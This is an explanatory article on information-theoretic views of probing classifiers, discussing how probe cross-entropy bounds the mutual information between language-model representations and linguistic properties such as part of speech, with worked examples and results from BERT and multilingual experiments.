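# Information-theoretic accounts of probing: what a probe measures and how strong it should be

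## Probing classifiers and the information theory behind them

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small machine-learning model trained to predict some property of a text, such as each word's part of speech, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. The network's weights stay fixed, so the probe can use only what the network already computes. If the probe does well on new text, researchers usually conclude that the network's internal numbers carry information about the property. The method became common in research on language models in the second half of the 2010s. From 2018, several researchers tried to explain what a probe's score measures in terms of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. They disagreed, including on the practical question of whether a probe should be as simple or as powerful as possible.

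### A probing experiment from start to finish

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran a typical experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018. The base version of BERT has twelve layers. Each layer computes a new vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for every word in a sentence from the previous layer's vectors for all the words. This vector is the word's representation at that layer. BERT was trained, without grammatical labels, to fill in hidden words and predict whether one sentence followed another, using about 3.3 billion tokens from books and Wikipedia.

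The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a body of English text in which every word has a part-of-speech tag checked by human annotators. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, count 45 tags and 39,832 sentences in the usual training portion. Tagging is a reasonable test of a representation because a word's tag often depends on its context. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the example of *love*, which can be a noun or a verb. In "love is blind", only the rest of the sentence shows that it is a noun.

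Liu and colleagues ran the sentences through BERT with its weights frozen and took each word's vector from each layer. (Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they used the vector of the last piece.) For every layer they trained a separate linear classifier. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each tag, and a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities:

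q(T | R) = softmax(W R + b)

Here R is the representation, T is the tag and q is the probe. Training changed only the weights W and b. It ran for up to 50 passes over the data, stopping early once the probe no longer improved. The probe was then scored on sentences outside its training set.

The sixth layer gave the best accuracy, 96.95%. The input layer, where BERT has not yet mixed in any context, gave 89.99%, and the twelfth layer gave 96.09%. A linear probe on GloVe, an older set of vectors in which each word has the same vector in every sentence, scored 90.49%, because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. The best earlier purpose-built tagger without pretrained contextual vectors had reached 97.96%. The probe on BERT's sixth layer therefore made about two thirds fewer errors than the one on GloVe, and came within about a percentage point of the specialised tagger.

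### Why researchers wanted such a test

Researchers turned to probing because neural networks are opaque. Belinkov's doctoral thesis (2018), which set out the same procedure as a general method, described the normal research cycle as designing a system, measuring its performance on the end task and redesigning it. A researcher can repeat this cycle many times and still not understand how the system works. Similarly, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) argues that comparing sentence embeddings (vectors that represent whole sentences) on practical tasks shows which performs better but does not adequately explain which linguistic properties they capture.

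Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, added that practical tasks are too complicated for diagnosis. A system may do well on them through a shortcut. On one benchmark of whether a sentence follows from another, checking for negation words alone gave good accuracy. They therefore built ten deliberately simple tasks, including predicting a sentence's length, the tense of its main verb, and whether two adjacent words had been swapped.

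Several groups developed the technique at about the same time under different names. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained "diagnostic classifiers" to test hypotheses about how a network processes nested arithmetic expressions. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, chose the word "probe". They studied image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

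### What early authors inferred from a good score

Belinkov (2021) reviewed this literature in *Probing Classifiers* and found that researchers took a good probe score to indicate at least three things: the quality of a representation, its readability, or the extractability of the information in it.

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues froze the encoder of a translation system and trained a part-of-speech classifier with one hidden layer on its vectors. They treated the classifier's score as a proxy for the quality of the vectors. For an Arabic-to-English system, the classifier scored 80.31% on human-made tags with vectors built from whole words and 93.66% with vectors built from characters. The character-based system also translated better. However, adding a second layer to the translation system improved translation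 even though that layer's vectors were worse than the first layer's for predicting parts of speech. The classifier's score therefore measures the vectors' quality only for the property being probed.

Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense classifier to mean that the encoder was storing "readable" tense information. In a 2016 paper quoted in Belinkov's review, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used accuracy to test whether semantic information was extractable. Hupkes and colleagues went further and sometimes took a good score as evidence of how the network does its own task. Some authors concluded from low scores that the property was absent, and others that it was absent or at least not there in a useful form. Belinkov observes that researchers often use terms like "quality" and "readability" without defining them precisely.

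The looseness matters because a good score is compatible with different facts about the representation. On the tense task, for example, Conneau and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies, with no sentence embedding, reached 77.7%, where guessing gives 50%. It could do this because English sentences are redundant. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense of the sentence. A vector could therefore support good tense predictions without encoding which verb is the main one. A probe needs only a statistical connection between the vector and the label, which information theory provides a way to measure.

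### The basic quantities

Suppose we draw a word at random from a large body of text. Let S be its sentence, T its part of speech and R its representation. Let p denote the true probabilities, which nobody knows exactly, and q(T | R) the probabilities the probe assigns.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about T before anyone looks at R. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise: one bit for a fair coin landing heads, about 3.3 bits for a one-in-ten event. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

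H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. Pimentel and colleagues estimated an entropy of 3.61 bits for an English collection with 16 tags. Their estimate is lower because some tags are much more common than others.

**Conditional entropy** is the average uncertainty about T that remains once R is known:

H(T | R) = −Σᵣ p(r) Σₜ p(t | r) log₂ p(t | r)

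**Mutual information** is the difference, the average number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between R and T is zero when they are statistically independent, and it never exceeds H(T). It includes every statistical connection between them, even indirect ones like the one in the tense example.

None of these can be read off a trained probe, since they all involve p. What a researcher can measure is **cross-entropy**, the average number of bits that the probe needs for the true labels:

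H_q(T | R) = −Σₜ,ᵣ p(t, r) log₂ q(t | r)

In practice, researchers estimate cross-entropy by averaging −log₂ q(t | r) over the labelled words in a test set. Training usually minimises cross-entropy too, so most early probing studies already used it, even when they reported accuracy. Belinkov's thesis used this fact to describe probe training as an attempt to maximise mutual information.

The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

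KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaged over the values of R, the divergence between p(T | R) and q(T | R) is the probe's fitting error, the price in bits of using the probe's probabilities in place of the true ones. The link to cross-entropy takes one line of algebra. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p plus log₂(p/q), taking averages gives

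H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + fitting error

The fitting error cannot be negative, so the expected cross-entropy is never less than H(T | R), although a small test set can give a lower value by chance. H(T) minus the probe's expected cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on I(T;R). For the English collection just mentioned, Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT and reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. By that estimate, the representation carries at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

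Last comes the **data-processing inequality**, a theorem about what happens when someone computes something further from R. For any function c,

I(T;c(R)) ≤ I(T;R)

By the data processing inequality, processing can lose information about T but cannot create it. This is consistent with BERT's rise from 89.99% at the input layer to 96.95% at the sixth, because a word's vector at the sixth layer is a function of the whole sentence and so can contain information that the word's own input vector lacked. The sixth-layer vector still cannot carry more information about T than the whole sentence S together with the word's position in it.

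### A worked example

Take a toy language in which every word is either a noun or a verb, with equal probability, so that H(T) = 1 bit. Let R take just two values, *a* and *b*. When R is *a*, the word is a noun with probability 0.9. When R is *b*, it is a noun with probability 0.1. For either value the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

so H(T | R) = 0.469 and I(T;R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A function that merely renames *a* and *b* preserves all 0.531 bits. One that maps both to the same symbol leaves none.

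A perfect probe answers 0.9 for "noun" on *a* and 0.1 on *b*. Now take a more timid probe, which answers 0.7 and 0.3. Its cross-entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.637 bits

and its fitting error is 0.637 − 0.469 = 0.168 bits. Yet it picks "noun" on *a* and "verb" on *b*, exactly as the perfect probe does, and is right 90% of the time. An overconfident probe that answers 0.99 and 0.01 is also right 90% of the time, and its cross-entropy is worse still, because it pays heavily for the one case in ten that it gets wrong.

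| Probe's probability of "noun" on *a* / *b* | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Fitting error (bits) | H(T) − cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 (perfect) | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.168 | 0.363 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 (ignores R) | 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0 |

The representation is the same in every row. Accuracy depends only on which label the probe ranks highest, so it cannot distinguish the top three rows. Cross-entropy can, but a researcher who measures 0.637 bits does not know how much of that is uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known and how much is the probe's fitting error.

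### What the score measures

Alain and Bengio ran into this problem early. They attached linear probes to each stage of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through its random layers. By the data-processing inequality, those layers cannot add information about which digit is in the picture, but they had changed the information's form so that a linear classifier could use more of it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of the same picture's raw file contents. The dump holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person in the lion's path. They concluded that neural networks are about producing computationally useful representations rather than about information content in the technical sense.

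That view favors a weak probe, and Liu and colleagues chose a linear one because they were interested in what is easy to extract. They acknowledged that a low score could then mean either that the vector does not contain the information or that the probe lacks the capacity to extract it. They checked this on ELMo, another language model of the period, with the task of spotting grammatical errors. The linear probe scored 29.37, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 47.45 on the same kind of vectors. The choice of probe makes little difference to accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, where Hewitt and Liang obtained 97.2% with a linear probe on ELMo and 97.3% with a multilayer one.

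Other researchers preferred stronger probes from the start. Conneau and colleagues made their training sets large enough for multilayer classifiers, in case the sentence vectors encoded a property non-linearly. In his thesis, Belinkov warned that a classifier that is too weak may miss information in the representation, while one that is too strong may find patterns that the original network cannot use. He chose one hidden layer as a compromise and reported that different classifiers mostly agreed on which representations were better, even though the stronger ones scored higher.

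A compromise of this kind does not settle what the probe's score is supposed to measure, and how strong the classifier should be depends on that. Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task, and they devised control tasks with random labels to examine the problem. If the score is supposed to estimate I(T;R), the fitting error is a nuisance, and a stronger classifier is the obvious way to reduce it. If the score is supposed to reflect how easily something else could use the information, a strong classifier may hide this.

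## Belinkov's account of probing as maximising mutual information

Belinkov (2018) connected probe training to mutual information in less than a page of *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, his thesis on translation and speech-recognition systems. One step of the derivation does not hold as he wrote it. His practical advice to compare representations rather than trust any single score mostly still holds after that step is corrected.

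### The derivation line by line

The derivation starts from the probe's training objective, the cross-entropy over the training set,

−Σ log q(t | r)

where the sum runs over the labelled examples. Belinkov describes this as an unbiased estimator of the conditional entropy,

H(T | R) = −E[log p(t | r)]

where E stands for the average over all cases. (An estimator is unbiased if it gives the right answer on average over many samples.) On this basis he treats minimising the cross-entropy as an attempt to minimise H(T | R). He then recalls the identity

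I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

and notes that H(T) is constant, because the labels are given and training the probe does not alter how often each one occurs. If H(T) stays the same and H(T | R) falls, I(T;R) must rise. He concludes that the procedure "attempts to maximize the mutual information" between the representation and the property.

The identity is correct, and H(T) is constant for any one set of labels, but the step from cross-entropy to conditional entropy is not justified. The formula for cross-entropy contains q, the probe's probabilities, whereas the formula for H(T | R) contains p, the true probabilities. Dividing the sum by the number of examples gives an average, but no step in the derivation replaces q with p.

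### What training can and cannot change

Training a probe cannot change H(T | R). That quantity depends only on how labels and representations occur together, which the text, the labels and the frozen network fix before the probe exists. I(T;R) is therefore fixed as well. What falls during training is the probe's own cross-entropy. Since this equals H(T | R) plus the fitting error,

H(T) − H_q(T | R) = I(T;R) − fitting error

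The left-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training raises the bound by shrinking the fitting error.

The toy language of nouns and verbs shows the difference. Suppose that partway through training, the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.7 on *a* and 0.3 on *b*, so the bound is 0.363 bits. With more training, the probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.2, and the bound rises to 0.478 bits. When they reach the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.531 bits, which was the value of I(T;R) throughout training. The bound reaches this value also because the probe can represent the true probabilities. With real vectors of several hundred numbers, nobody knows how far the bound is below the true value when training stops.

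Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, credit Belinkov with the idea and restate it in this more accurate form, in which probe training maximises a lower bound on I(T;R). They extend it to fine-tuning, where a researcher continues to train some of the network's own layers on the new task. If the first ten layers are frozen and the later ones are trained, the later layers act as a large probe on the tenth layer's output. As in ordinary probing, training doesn't change the information in that output.

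The phrase "maximising mutual information" makes more sense when training changes the network that produces the representations, because R itself then changes. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes the training of language encoders this way. Even then, the training objective in practice is a lower bound on the mutual information, because maximising the mutual information directly is generally intractable with modern neural networks.

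In his later review of the field, Belinkov writes that training a probe can be seen as "estimating" the mutual information, and cites the same page of his thesis. "Estimating" is a better word than "maximising", because training a probe does not change the mutual information. However, the expected value of the estimate on new data is never above I(T;R), and Pimentel and colleagues based their case for stronger probes on this fact.

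### When the cross-entropy is a biased estimate

An imperfect probe makes the estimate of H(T | R) too high. If a researcher fixes a probe and scores it on fresh examples, the average of −log q is an unbiased estimate of the probe's cross-entropy, which exceeds H(T | R) by the fitting error. More test data reduces only the random error. In the toy language, the cross-entropy of the probe that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.168 bits above the true 0.469, however large the test set.

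Belinkov's formula sums over the training set, and scoring a probe on the data it was fitted to pushes the estimate of mutual information upwards. Suppose a researcher collects ten words with R = *a* and ten with R = *b*, and sets the probe's probabilities to the proportions of nouns in this sample. About 35% of the time, all ten words at *a* will be nouns. The probe then gives "noun" a probability of 1 at *a* and has zero cross-entropy on those words. Averaged over all possible samples, the cross-entropy on the training words is about 0.385 bits, well below the true 0.469. On average, the researcher would therefore infer 1 − 0.385 = 0.615 bits of mutual information from a representation that carries 0.531. A large probe with few examples can overestimate by even more, since it may memorise every label and bring its training cross-entropy close to zero.

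The cross-entropy is therefore an unbiased estimator of H(T | R) if the probe's probabilities match the true ones and the examples were not used to choose the probe. Belinkov scored his probes on separate test sets, which avoids the bias from scoring them on their training data but does not remove the error from differences between the probe's probabilities and the true ones.

### Belinkov's advice on choosing a probe

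Belinkov uses a probe with one hidden layer as a compromise between the risk that a weak probe misses information and the risk that a strong one finds patterns the network cannot use. He does not claim that this avoids both risks, and relies instead on comparing layers and models using the same kind of probe and the same labels. If the probe underrates every layer by about the same amount, the comparison between layers is still right even though each score is too low. He thinks the method is powerful because it allows such comparisons.

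In Belinkov's tagging experiments on translation systems, the probe is given one word's vector at a time. A classifier given the vectors for the whole sentence might tag words more accurately, but Belinkov wanted to test the individual vectors rather than build the best tagger. In information-theoretic terms, the two classifiers measure different quantities, because the vectors for a whole sentence can carry more information about a word's tag than that word's vector alone. Adding a hidden layer, by contrast, affects only the size of the fitting error.

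Belinkov's worry about strong probes does not follow from the derivation. I(T;R) includes every pattern that connects the representation to the property, whether or not the network can use it, so a probe that finds more of these patterns gives a better estimate of I(T;R). The worry makes sense only if the researcher wants to know how the network uses its representations, and Belinkov later stressed that a probe's score does not show this.

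Belinkov tested the effect of the classifier by probing DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition system with two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent ones. Each probe had to identify which of 60 phones (individual speech sounds) a speaker was producing in a short slice of audio. Always guessing the most common phone would give an accuracy of 7.25%.

| Representation | Linear probe (%) | One hidden layer (%) | Two hidden layers (%) |
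|---|---|---|---|
| Input (spectrogram) | 31.57 | 36.64 | 38.04 |
| Convolutional 1 | 39.72 | 45.99 | 47.61 |
| Convolutional 2 | 14.87 | 16.86 | 17.52 |
| Recurrent 1 | 21.12 | 23.19 | 23.71 |
| Recurrent 2 | 24.18 | 27.22 | 28.02 |
| Recurrent 3 | 25.75 | 29.39 | 29.92 |
| Recurrent 4 | 27.12 | 32.08 | 32.69 |
| Recurrent 5 | 29.86 | 33.67 | 34.02 |
| Recurrent 6 | 24.54 | 26.96 | 28.01 |
| Recurrent 7 | 19.18 | 21.57 | 21.94 |

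The larger probes score higher in every row, but the ranking hardly changes. Ten representations make 45 pairs, and 44 of them keep the same order under all three probes. The other pair is nearly tied. The sixth recurrent layer scores 0.36 percentage points higher than the second with the linear probe, but 0.26 and 0.01 points lower with the probes that have hidden layers.

### When a ranking survives a change of probe

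A line of algebra gives the condition for a stable ranking. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write the cross-entropy as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + fitting error

A low cross-entropy can therefore come from high mutual information or from a small fitting error. Now take two layers with representations R₁ and R₂, and let E₁ and E₂ be the fitting errors of the same kind of probe on each. Subtracting one cross-entropy from the other removes H(T):

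H_q(T | R₂) − H_q(T | R₁) = [I(T;R₁) − I(T;R₂)] − [E₁ − E₂]

If R₁ carries more information about T than R₂ does, the probe will rank R₁ first only if I(T;R₁) − I(T;R₂) is greater than E₁ − E₂. Switching to another kind of probe changes the fitting errors but not the mutual information. Both probes will therefore rank the layers correctly if the difference in mutual information exceeds the difference in fitting error for each probe. The fitting errors can be large, provided they are similar for the two layers.

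Fitting error can reverse the ranking of two representations. The toy representation carries 0.531 bits. A second representation consists of two numbers, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The word is a noun if the numbers differ and a verb if they match, so this representation carries the full 1 bit. A linear probe cannot use any of it, because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the matching pairs from the differing ones. The best it can do is assign each class a probability of 0.5 every time, which leaves a fitting error of 1 bit. The linear probe has no fitting error on the toy representation. It therefore ranks that one first, because the 1-bit difference in fitting error outweighs the 0.469-bit difference in mutual information. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether the numbers differ, and given enough training data it will rank the second representation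 first.

Agreement between probes is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three speech classifiers are similar, and if they all extract information poorly from the same layer, they will agree with one another but still rank the layers' mutual information wrongly. The algebra does not apply exactly to the speech results either, because they are accuracies rather than cross-entropies.

The amount of training data can also create differences in fitting error. DeepSpeech2 reduces the number of time steps as it processes audio, so the probe had about 988,000 training examples for the spectrogram, 494,000 after the first convolutional layer and 234,000 after the second. Belinkov acknowledged that this made the comparison not entirely fair. He repeated the experiment without the reduction, using the probe with one hidden layer, and accuracy again fell sharply at the second convolutional layer,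 so a smaller training set cannot be the main reason for the fall.

If a linear probe on a layer's complete output does better than one on the layer before, the improvement must come from a smaller fitting error, because the data-processing inequality means the later layer cannot contain more information about the label. Alain and Bengio met this difficulty when comparing the layers of their digit network.

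Choi and colleagues studied this pattern in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, using a 76-word recognition task. With a linear probe, the estimated mutual information was highest in the middle of the network. When they trained all the later layers as the probe instead, the estimate was higher at every layer. They concluded that the middle layers made information about words easier for a linear probe to use, rather than adding that information. The experiment is weakened by the linear probe receiving an average of the vectors over time, to which the inequality does not strictly apply, and by the early layers having the largest probes when the later layers served as the probe. Even so, it gives a good reason not to read a linear probe's ranking of layers as a ranking of their mutual information.

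In his review, Belinkov describes the evidence for stable rankings as somewhat anecdotal and notes that a different measure, such as selectivity, can reverse them. He still thinks probing supports relative claims about the quality of a representation better than absolute ones.

### Comparing different properties

H(T) cancels in a comparison between two layers because both probes predict the same labels. Belinkov also recommends testing one representation on several properties, to see what kinds of information it captures. H(T) then differs between properties, so raw scores can mislead. In the speech experiments, the probes identified broad classes of sound, such as vowels and nasals, far more accurately than individual phones. Yet the phone determines the class, so by the data-processing inequality the representation carries at least as much information about the phone. The class is easier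 to predict because its entropy, H(T), is lower.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with two targets and a random number X between 0 and 10. The first target is always 0. The second equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly and the second poorly, even though only the second depends on X. Their point is sound, but they miscalculate the mutual information between X and the second target as 1.66 bits by treating log₂ 10 as the entropy of X. Because X is continuous, log₂ 10 is a differential entropy, which depends on the units. If X ran from 0 to 1, the same formula would give zero. The true mutual information is infinite, because half the time the target gives X to unlimited precision.

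A discrete version avoids this. Let R take one of eight equally likely values, 1 to 8. Property T₁ is always 0. Property T₂ depends on a fair coin toss, and equals R on heads and 0 on tails. A perfect probe can't predict the toss, so it assigns probability 1/2 to R's value and 1/2 to 0. The entropy of T₂ is 2.5 bits, because half the time it is 0, which carries 1 bit of surprise, and half the time it is one of eight values that each have probability 1/16 and carry 4 bits.

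| Property | H(T) (bits) | Perfect probe's accuracy | Perfect probe's cross-entropy (bits) | I(T;R) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁, always 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| T₂, R or 0 by coin toss | 2.5 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |

R seems to carry more information about the constant T₁ when judged by accuracy or cross-entropy. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T), as in Belinkov's identity, gives the correct order. But the probe in this example is perfect. With a real probe, the result for each property still includes a fitting error, so R may seem to carry few bits about a property only because the probe is bad at extracting it.

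## Pimentel et al.'s case for the strongest probe

Belinkov used mutual information to describe what training a probe does. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that the goal of probing should be to estimate the mutual information I(T;R). If so, a researcher should always use the probe that predicts the property best, however complex it is. This went against the common advice to keep probes simple.

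### The random variables

Pimentel and colleagues consider a word drawn at random from a language. They add its position i in the sentence and its type W to the variables S, T and R. The type is the word regardless of context, so every occurrence of *love* has the same type. The true distribution p(t, s, i) gives the probability of each combination of tag, sentence and position, and a labelled corpus is a sample from it.

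The sentence and the position determine R, so BERT adds no randomness. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many sentences, so R has only countably many possible values, even though each value is a vector of real numbers. The definition also makes I(T;R) depend on the text as well as the network, so the same BERT model could have different values of I(T;R) on newspaper articles and text messages.

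### From cross-entropy to a bound

Belinkov's derivation moved from the probe's probabilities q to the true probabilities p without justification. Pimentel and colleagues keep the two apart. Because the cross-entropy exceeds H(T | R) by the fitting error, they obtain a lower bound on the mutual information that falls short by exactly that error:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

This is a variational bound: it replaces a distribution that nobody knows with one that a researcher can vary.

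Suppose that a linear probe needs 0.40 bits per word on some set of vectors, and a three-layer network needs 0.25 bits on the same vectors and labels. H(T) and I(T;R) are the same for both, so the network's fitting error must be 0.15 bits smaller. Nobody knows the size of either fitting error, but the network gives the better estimate. The formula has no term for the number of layers or parameters, and the expected value of the bound on new text never exceeds I(T;R), however powerful the probe. A researcher who wants to estimate the mutual information therefore has no reason to limit the probe's power.

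Pimentel and colleagues summarise this as "Bigger Probes are Better", but their argument supports choosing the best-performing probe, whatever its size. A large network trained on a few thousand words may overfit and do worse on new text than a linear probe, and the linear probe then gives the tighter bound. Performance must be measured by cross-entropy because an overconfident probe can be as accurate as one that predicts the true probabilities and still give a looser bound.

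The argument also depends on the premise that the goal of probing is to estimate I(T;R). Alain and Bengio wanted to know whether a simple classifier could use the information, which a tighter estimate of I(T;R) would not have shown. Pimentel and colleagues suspect that many researchers who prefer simple probes have a similar goal but don't state it.

### Control functions

The estimate for English is at least 3.38 of 3.61 bits. Much of this information may come from the word alone, as the probe's high accuracy on GloVe's context-free vectors suggests, so an estimate of I(T;R) needs a baseline.

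Hewitt and Liang's control tasks provide a baseline by keeping the vectors and replacing the labels with random ones. Pimentel and colleagues instead keep the labels T and change the vectors by applying a control function c to the representation R. By the data-processing inequality, c(R) cannot contain more information about T than R does, so I(T;c(R)) ≤ I(T;R).

Their experiments use control functions that remove the sentence context. Such a function works in two steps. The first, called id, maps a BERT vector to the type of the word it came from. The second, e, is a look-up table with one fixed vector for each word type. Together they give

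c(R) = e(id(R))

Given BERT's vector for *love* in "love is blind", id returns the word *love*, and e returns the table's vector for *love*, which is the same in every sentence.

The function id has to exist, because otherwise c(R) would not be a function of R and the data-processing inequality would not apply. Researchers don't have to compute it, since they already know which word each vector belongs to and can look that word up in the table. The function exists as long as BERT never gives two different words exactly the same vector. Pimentel et al. make the stronger assumption that every vector is unique to its sentence and position, which they also use to argue that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

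Applying the inequality at each step gives

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;W) ≥ I(T;e(W))

If the table gives every word a different vector, the word can be recovered from its vector, so the last two quantities are equal. Any such table carries the same information about parts of speech, even if its vectors are random.

### The gain

The gain is the information about T that the control function removes:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

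It is equal to the conditional mutual information I(T;R | c(R)), which is what R adds about T for someone who already knows c(R). The proof is short. By definition,

I(T;R | c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R, c(R))

Since c(R) is computed from R, anyone who knows R knows c(R). The last term is therefore H(T | R), and the right-hand side is the gain.

When the control keeps only the word, the gain measures how much the context in BERT's vector reduces uncertainty about the part of speech once the word is known. Suppose that one word in ten is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, and that each of the other nine always has the same tag. Then H(T | W) is 0.1 bits, so even a representation that always resolves the ambiguity has a gain of only 0.1 bits. A small gain can therefore result from a language having few ambiguous words rather than from a weakness in BERT.

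### Why an estimated gain can be negative

The true gain cannot be negative, because c(R) never carries more information than R. Estimating it takes two probes, however. Let q₁ be a probe on the BERT vectors with fitting error E₁, and q₂ a probe on the control vectors with fitting error E₂. The estimated gain is the difference between their cross-entropies:

estimated gain = H_q₂(T | c(R)) − H_q₁(T | R) = true gain + E₂ − E₁

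The estimate is negative whenever E₁ is larger than the true gain and E₂ combined. Since neither fitting error can be negative, the same equation gives two bounds:

estimated gain − E₂ ≤ true gain ≤ estimated gain + E₁

The upper bound on the gain is H_q₂(T | c(R)) − H(T | R), which falls as the control probe improves. The lower bound is H(T | c(R)) − H_q₁(T | R), which rises as the probe on BERT improves. Pimentel and colleagues pair each probe with the wrong bound, but this does not affect their procedure of training each probe separately to the lowest cross-entropy it can reach. Neither bound can be calculated, because E₁ and E₂ are unknown. The estimated gain may be too high or too low.

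The earlier example of a representation made of two random binary numbers shows how far the estimated gain can be from the true gain. The word is a noun if the numbers differ and a verb if they match. A control function that returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match preserves all the representation's information about T, so the true gain is zero. A linear probe cannot use the original pair, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. Given the control function's output, it predicts every word's part of speech perfectly, so its cross-entropy is zero. The estimated gain is −1 bit because the control function compares the two numbers, which the linear probe cannot do.

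### The experiment on eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to a multilingual version of BERT in English and ten languages that NLP researchers often neglect. The labelled text came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of corpora in many languages annotated in a common format. The training sets ranged from a few thousand words in languages such as Tamil to more than a million in Czech.

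The probes predicted two properties. One was part of speech. The other was the dependency label, which names a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, Pimentel and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces. They compared BERT with three look-up tables:

- fastText, a set of pretrained vectors that draws partly on the sequences of letters within each word
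- "one-hot" vectors, which start out random for each word type and are adjusted while the probe trains
- random vectors that stay fixed.

To get close to the true mutual information, Pimentel et al. used multilayer networks in which each hidden layer was half as wide as the one before. For every estimate they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen numbers of layers, layer widths and rates of dropout (a technique that reduces overfitting). They kept the network with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and then measured its cross-entropy on a separate test set, because choosing the network by its test score would have favoured networks that did well on the test set by chance.

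For English parts of speech, the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so the estimated gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). The gain over one-hot vectors was about 0.4 bits. BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish the estimated gain was −4.2%. On dependency labels, where context should matter more, the gain was at most 12%.

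The accuracies of the same probes show a similar pattern:

| Language | Part of speech: BERT (%) | fastText (%) | One-hot (%) | Dependency label: BERT (%) | fastText (%) | One-hot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 92 | 93 | 82 | 87 | 83 | 71 |
| Czech | 98 | 98 | 91 | 91 | 88 | 80 |
| English | 95 | 90 | 85 | 91 | 78 | 72 |
| Finnish | 95 | 96 | 82 | 87 | 85 | 65 |
| Indonesian | 92 | 92 | 86 | 85 | 76 | 69 |
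| Korean | 92 | 85 | 73 | 92 | 84 | 68 |
| Marathi | 83 | 79 | 68 | 75 | 70 | 61 |
| Tamil | 88 | 89 | 64 | 76 | 74 | 51 |
| Telugu | 91 | 92 | 78 | 80 | 78 | 67 |
| Turkish | 92 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 75 | 59 |
| Urdu | 92 | 91 | 88 | 87 | 80 | 76 |

On part-of-speech tagging, BERT does better than fastText in four languages, worse in five and equally well in two. On dependency labeling, it does better in all eleven. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most of the information needed to tag parts of speech is in the word itself, and that the task is not a very informative test of contextual representations.

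### How much the gains can be trusted

The differences among the three tables show roughly how large the fitting errors are. One-hot and random vectors differ for every word, and fastText vectors nearly always do, so all three should carry practically the same information about T. Yet in English the cross-entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText, 0.64 with one-hot vectors and 0.72 with random ones. Fitting error must account for almost all of this 0.33-bit spread, which is twice the estimated gain of BERT over fastText.

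Words missing from the training set explain much of this spread. A probe on one-hot or random vectors can only guess the tags of these words. FastText already places similar words near one another and can build a vector for a new word from its letters. Part of BERT's apparent gain over one-hot vectors therefore comes from pretraining, which makes new words easier to tag, rather than from sentence context.

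In Turkish, where the gain was negative, the cross-entropy was about 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Since H(T) is 3.03 bits, the BERT probe shows that BERT's vectors carry at least 2.67 bits about T, and the fastText probe shows that fastText's carry at least 2.80. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's vectors must carry at least as much as fastText's, so the best available bound for BERT comes from the fastText probe.

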